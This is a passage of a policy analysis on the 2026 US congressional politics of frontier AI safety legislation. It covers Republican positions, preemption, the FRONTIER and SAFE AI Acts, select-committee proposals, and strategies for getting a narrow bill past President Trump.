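Thune went further than Johnson, saying of frontier models in an interview, "Guardrails there make sense to me." *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) contrasted this with the position of President Trump, who had called the danger a hoax and written that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Nine days later Thune told Axios that Trump was "not really dug in" against guardrails (Kight, 2026, *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*). Thune had talked to the president and was well placed to know, but he was also trying to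 win support for a bill.

Other Republicans took a middle position. Thom Tillis of North Carolina rejected the word "hoax" but told Roll Call that the industry should work out its own rules first and Congress could then write some of them into law. Senators said the subject hardly came up at the Republicans' policy lunch on 15 September, at the height of the public alarm.

### Which obstacles narrowing removes

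| Obstacle | Does a narrower bill remove it? | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes over unrelated subjects | Yes | The stuck cybersecurity renewal in the June draft |
| Too many committees | Mostly | Two committees for the FRONTIER Act |
| Preemption | Only if the sponsors narrow that clause too | Cantwell's objection to weak federal rules that displace state law |
| Who tests the models | No | Cantwell's demand for the national laboratories |
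| Power to block a model | No | Anthropic's objection to an ongoing injunction power |
| Lobbying by frontier developers | No | The hold-up in late October |
| Opposition to any binding rules | No, or only slightly | Johnson's and Trump's statements in September |

Preemption's effect on the bill's chances is the hardest to judge. The FRONTIER Act gained supporters when its sponsors narrowed the preemption clause, but Roll Call reported in September that preemption still made the bill unpopular with some safety advocates and Democrats. Sponsors cannot simply remove the clause, because relief from state laws is the main thing the bill offers to Republicans and companies that dislike regulation. The compromise satisfied Public Knowledge and Charlie Bullock but may not satisfy 60 senators.

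A narrow bill could slightly soften opposition to regulation in general. A Republican who fears rules for every business that uses AI may accept rules for five companies, and that seems close to Thune's view. A narrow bill will not persuade anyone who thinks the danger is imaginary. Such a person might find a broad bill easier to support, since it would at least contain something useful.

### The new Democratic majorities

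Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the election on 3 November and will control the agenda from January. Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) published a letter on 19 November estimating that they could hold as many as 56 Senate seats. With 56, they would need four Republicans to end debate, whereas Republicans recently needed seven Democrats. A Speaker who opposed legislation will also lose control of the House floor.

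More than half of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to exit polls cited by Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*. The question combined the two subjects, so voters angry about power bills gave the same answer as voters afraid of a pandemic. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI, but "guardrails" could mean anything from the FRONTIER Act to a permanent ban on superintelligence.

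On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of her revised FRONTIER Act, and three other House members, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy, released an outline of another frontier bill, the SAFE AI Act. The SAFE AI Act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties and a "targeted" emergency power to stop dangerous models, according to Jacobs's office (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Like Trahan's revisions, it would set a federal floor.

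Jacobs's office calls the proposal "broad", but it covers only frontier AI, so it counts as narrow here. Maloy's support is evidence that a federal floor can attract at least one Republican. She likes the outline partly because it lets Utah write its own safeguards. Still, the two plans are so similar that their sponsors will probably have to merge them or persuade a committee chair to pick one. Beyer said the group was still taking advice on the text and working with the relevant committees.

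### A new committee for AI

Senate Democrats have meanwhile been arguing about who should write the legislation, and the argument has become part of a leadership contest. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland is challenging Schumer for majority leader. John Hickenlooper of Colorado, in his letter to both men, asked for a "day-one plan" on AI and suggested a select committee, a temporary panel for a single subject. Ruben Gallego of Arizona had asked for one in September, after Coxon's resignation, according to his office's *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*. Lieu has privately pitched the same idea to House Democratic leaders.

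Van Hollen replied with a different plan. He would move existing bipartisan bills first, set up a joint committee of both chambers, and have the current committees oversee the industry (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). His legislative list includes mandatory independent evaluations and developer liability, but also electricity costs, export controls and an antitrust bill. Hickenlooper's three priorities were affordability, accountability and AI safety. Neither senator proposes to start with frontier models and leave the rest for later.

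A select committee could help a frontier bill or delay it. If it can only hold hearings, it adds another group of senators seeking to influence the bill, and the existing committees still have to approve it. If the Senate lets it write legislation, it could settle disputes between committees. The House did this in 2002, when a select committee collected recommendations from a dozen standing committees and produced the bill that created the Department of Homeland Security. The House passed that bill about a month after it was introduced. A committee with that power would remove much of the advantage that narrow bills now have, because a broad AI bill would no longer have to pass through six committees separately.

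Hickok and Rotenberg care more about whether the public can watch than about which committee does the work. They criticise Schumer for holding much of the Senate's AI work behind closed doors in 2023. The September talks had a similar problem, since companies and advocacy groups could comment on a draft that the public could not read. Some privacy probably helps senators compromise, but a narrow bill directly affects only a few wealthy companies, so it is especially important that other people can see what those companies are asking for.

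Democrats say they want to move fast. Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) described a debate over how to establish guardrails quickly in the next Congress. By 4 December the party was focusing on the most serious harms, according to the headline of Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). But Democrats now also have to satisfy voters who care more about data centres, so the party's leaders may find a broad agenda harder to resist than Trahan did in July.

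### Getting past the president

Trump remains president until January 2029. Overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 House members if everyone votes. With 56 Democratic senators, supporters would need 11 Republicans, compared with four to end debate. Londono concludes that the new Congress should write light rules that Trump could accept. Trump could also let a bill become law without signing it if he did not want to be seen changing his mind. This happens when the president does nothing for ten days (not counting Sundays) while Congress is in session.

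Preemption makes a deal with Trump difficult. In his December 2025 executive order, he asked for a federal law that would displace conflicting state laws, while both November proposals would set only a floor. A federal floor therefore wins over Democrats and safety groups by giving up what the White House most wanted from an AI bill. A shorter bill would not resolve this conflict. Sponsors could offer Trump limited preemption of the state frontier laws, as the July version of the FRONTIER Act did, but Cantwell and others would then ask for stronger federal rules in return.

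Congress could instead attach a frontier bill to something the president finds hard to reject, such as the annual defence bill. In December 2020 Trump vetoed that year's bill, partly because it did not repeal a law that protects internet companies from lawsuits. Congress overrode him by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. Members have already tried to use the defence bill for AI legislation. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported on one attempt in September.

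Attaching a narrow bill to a defence bill is risky, because the negotiators who settle the final text can quietly drop it, as they did with the GAIN AI Act's chip export rules in 2025. But this approach lets supporters keep their bill narrow and still gain votes from a larger package. A 74-page bill on one subject is much easier to fit into a defence bill than a 269-page bill with its own workforce title, and senators who would not vote for it separately may accept it to get the rest of the package.
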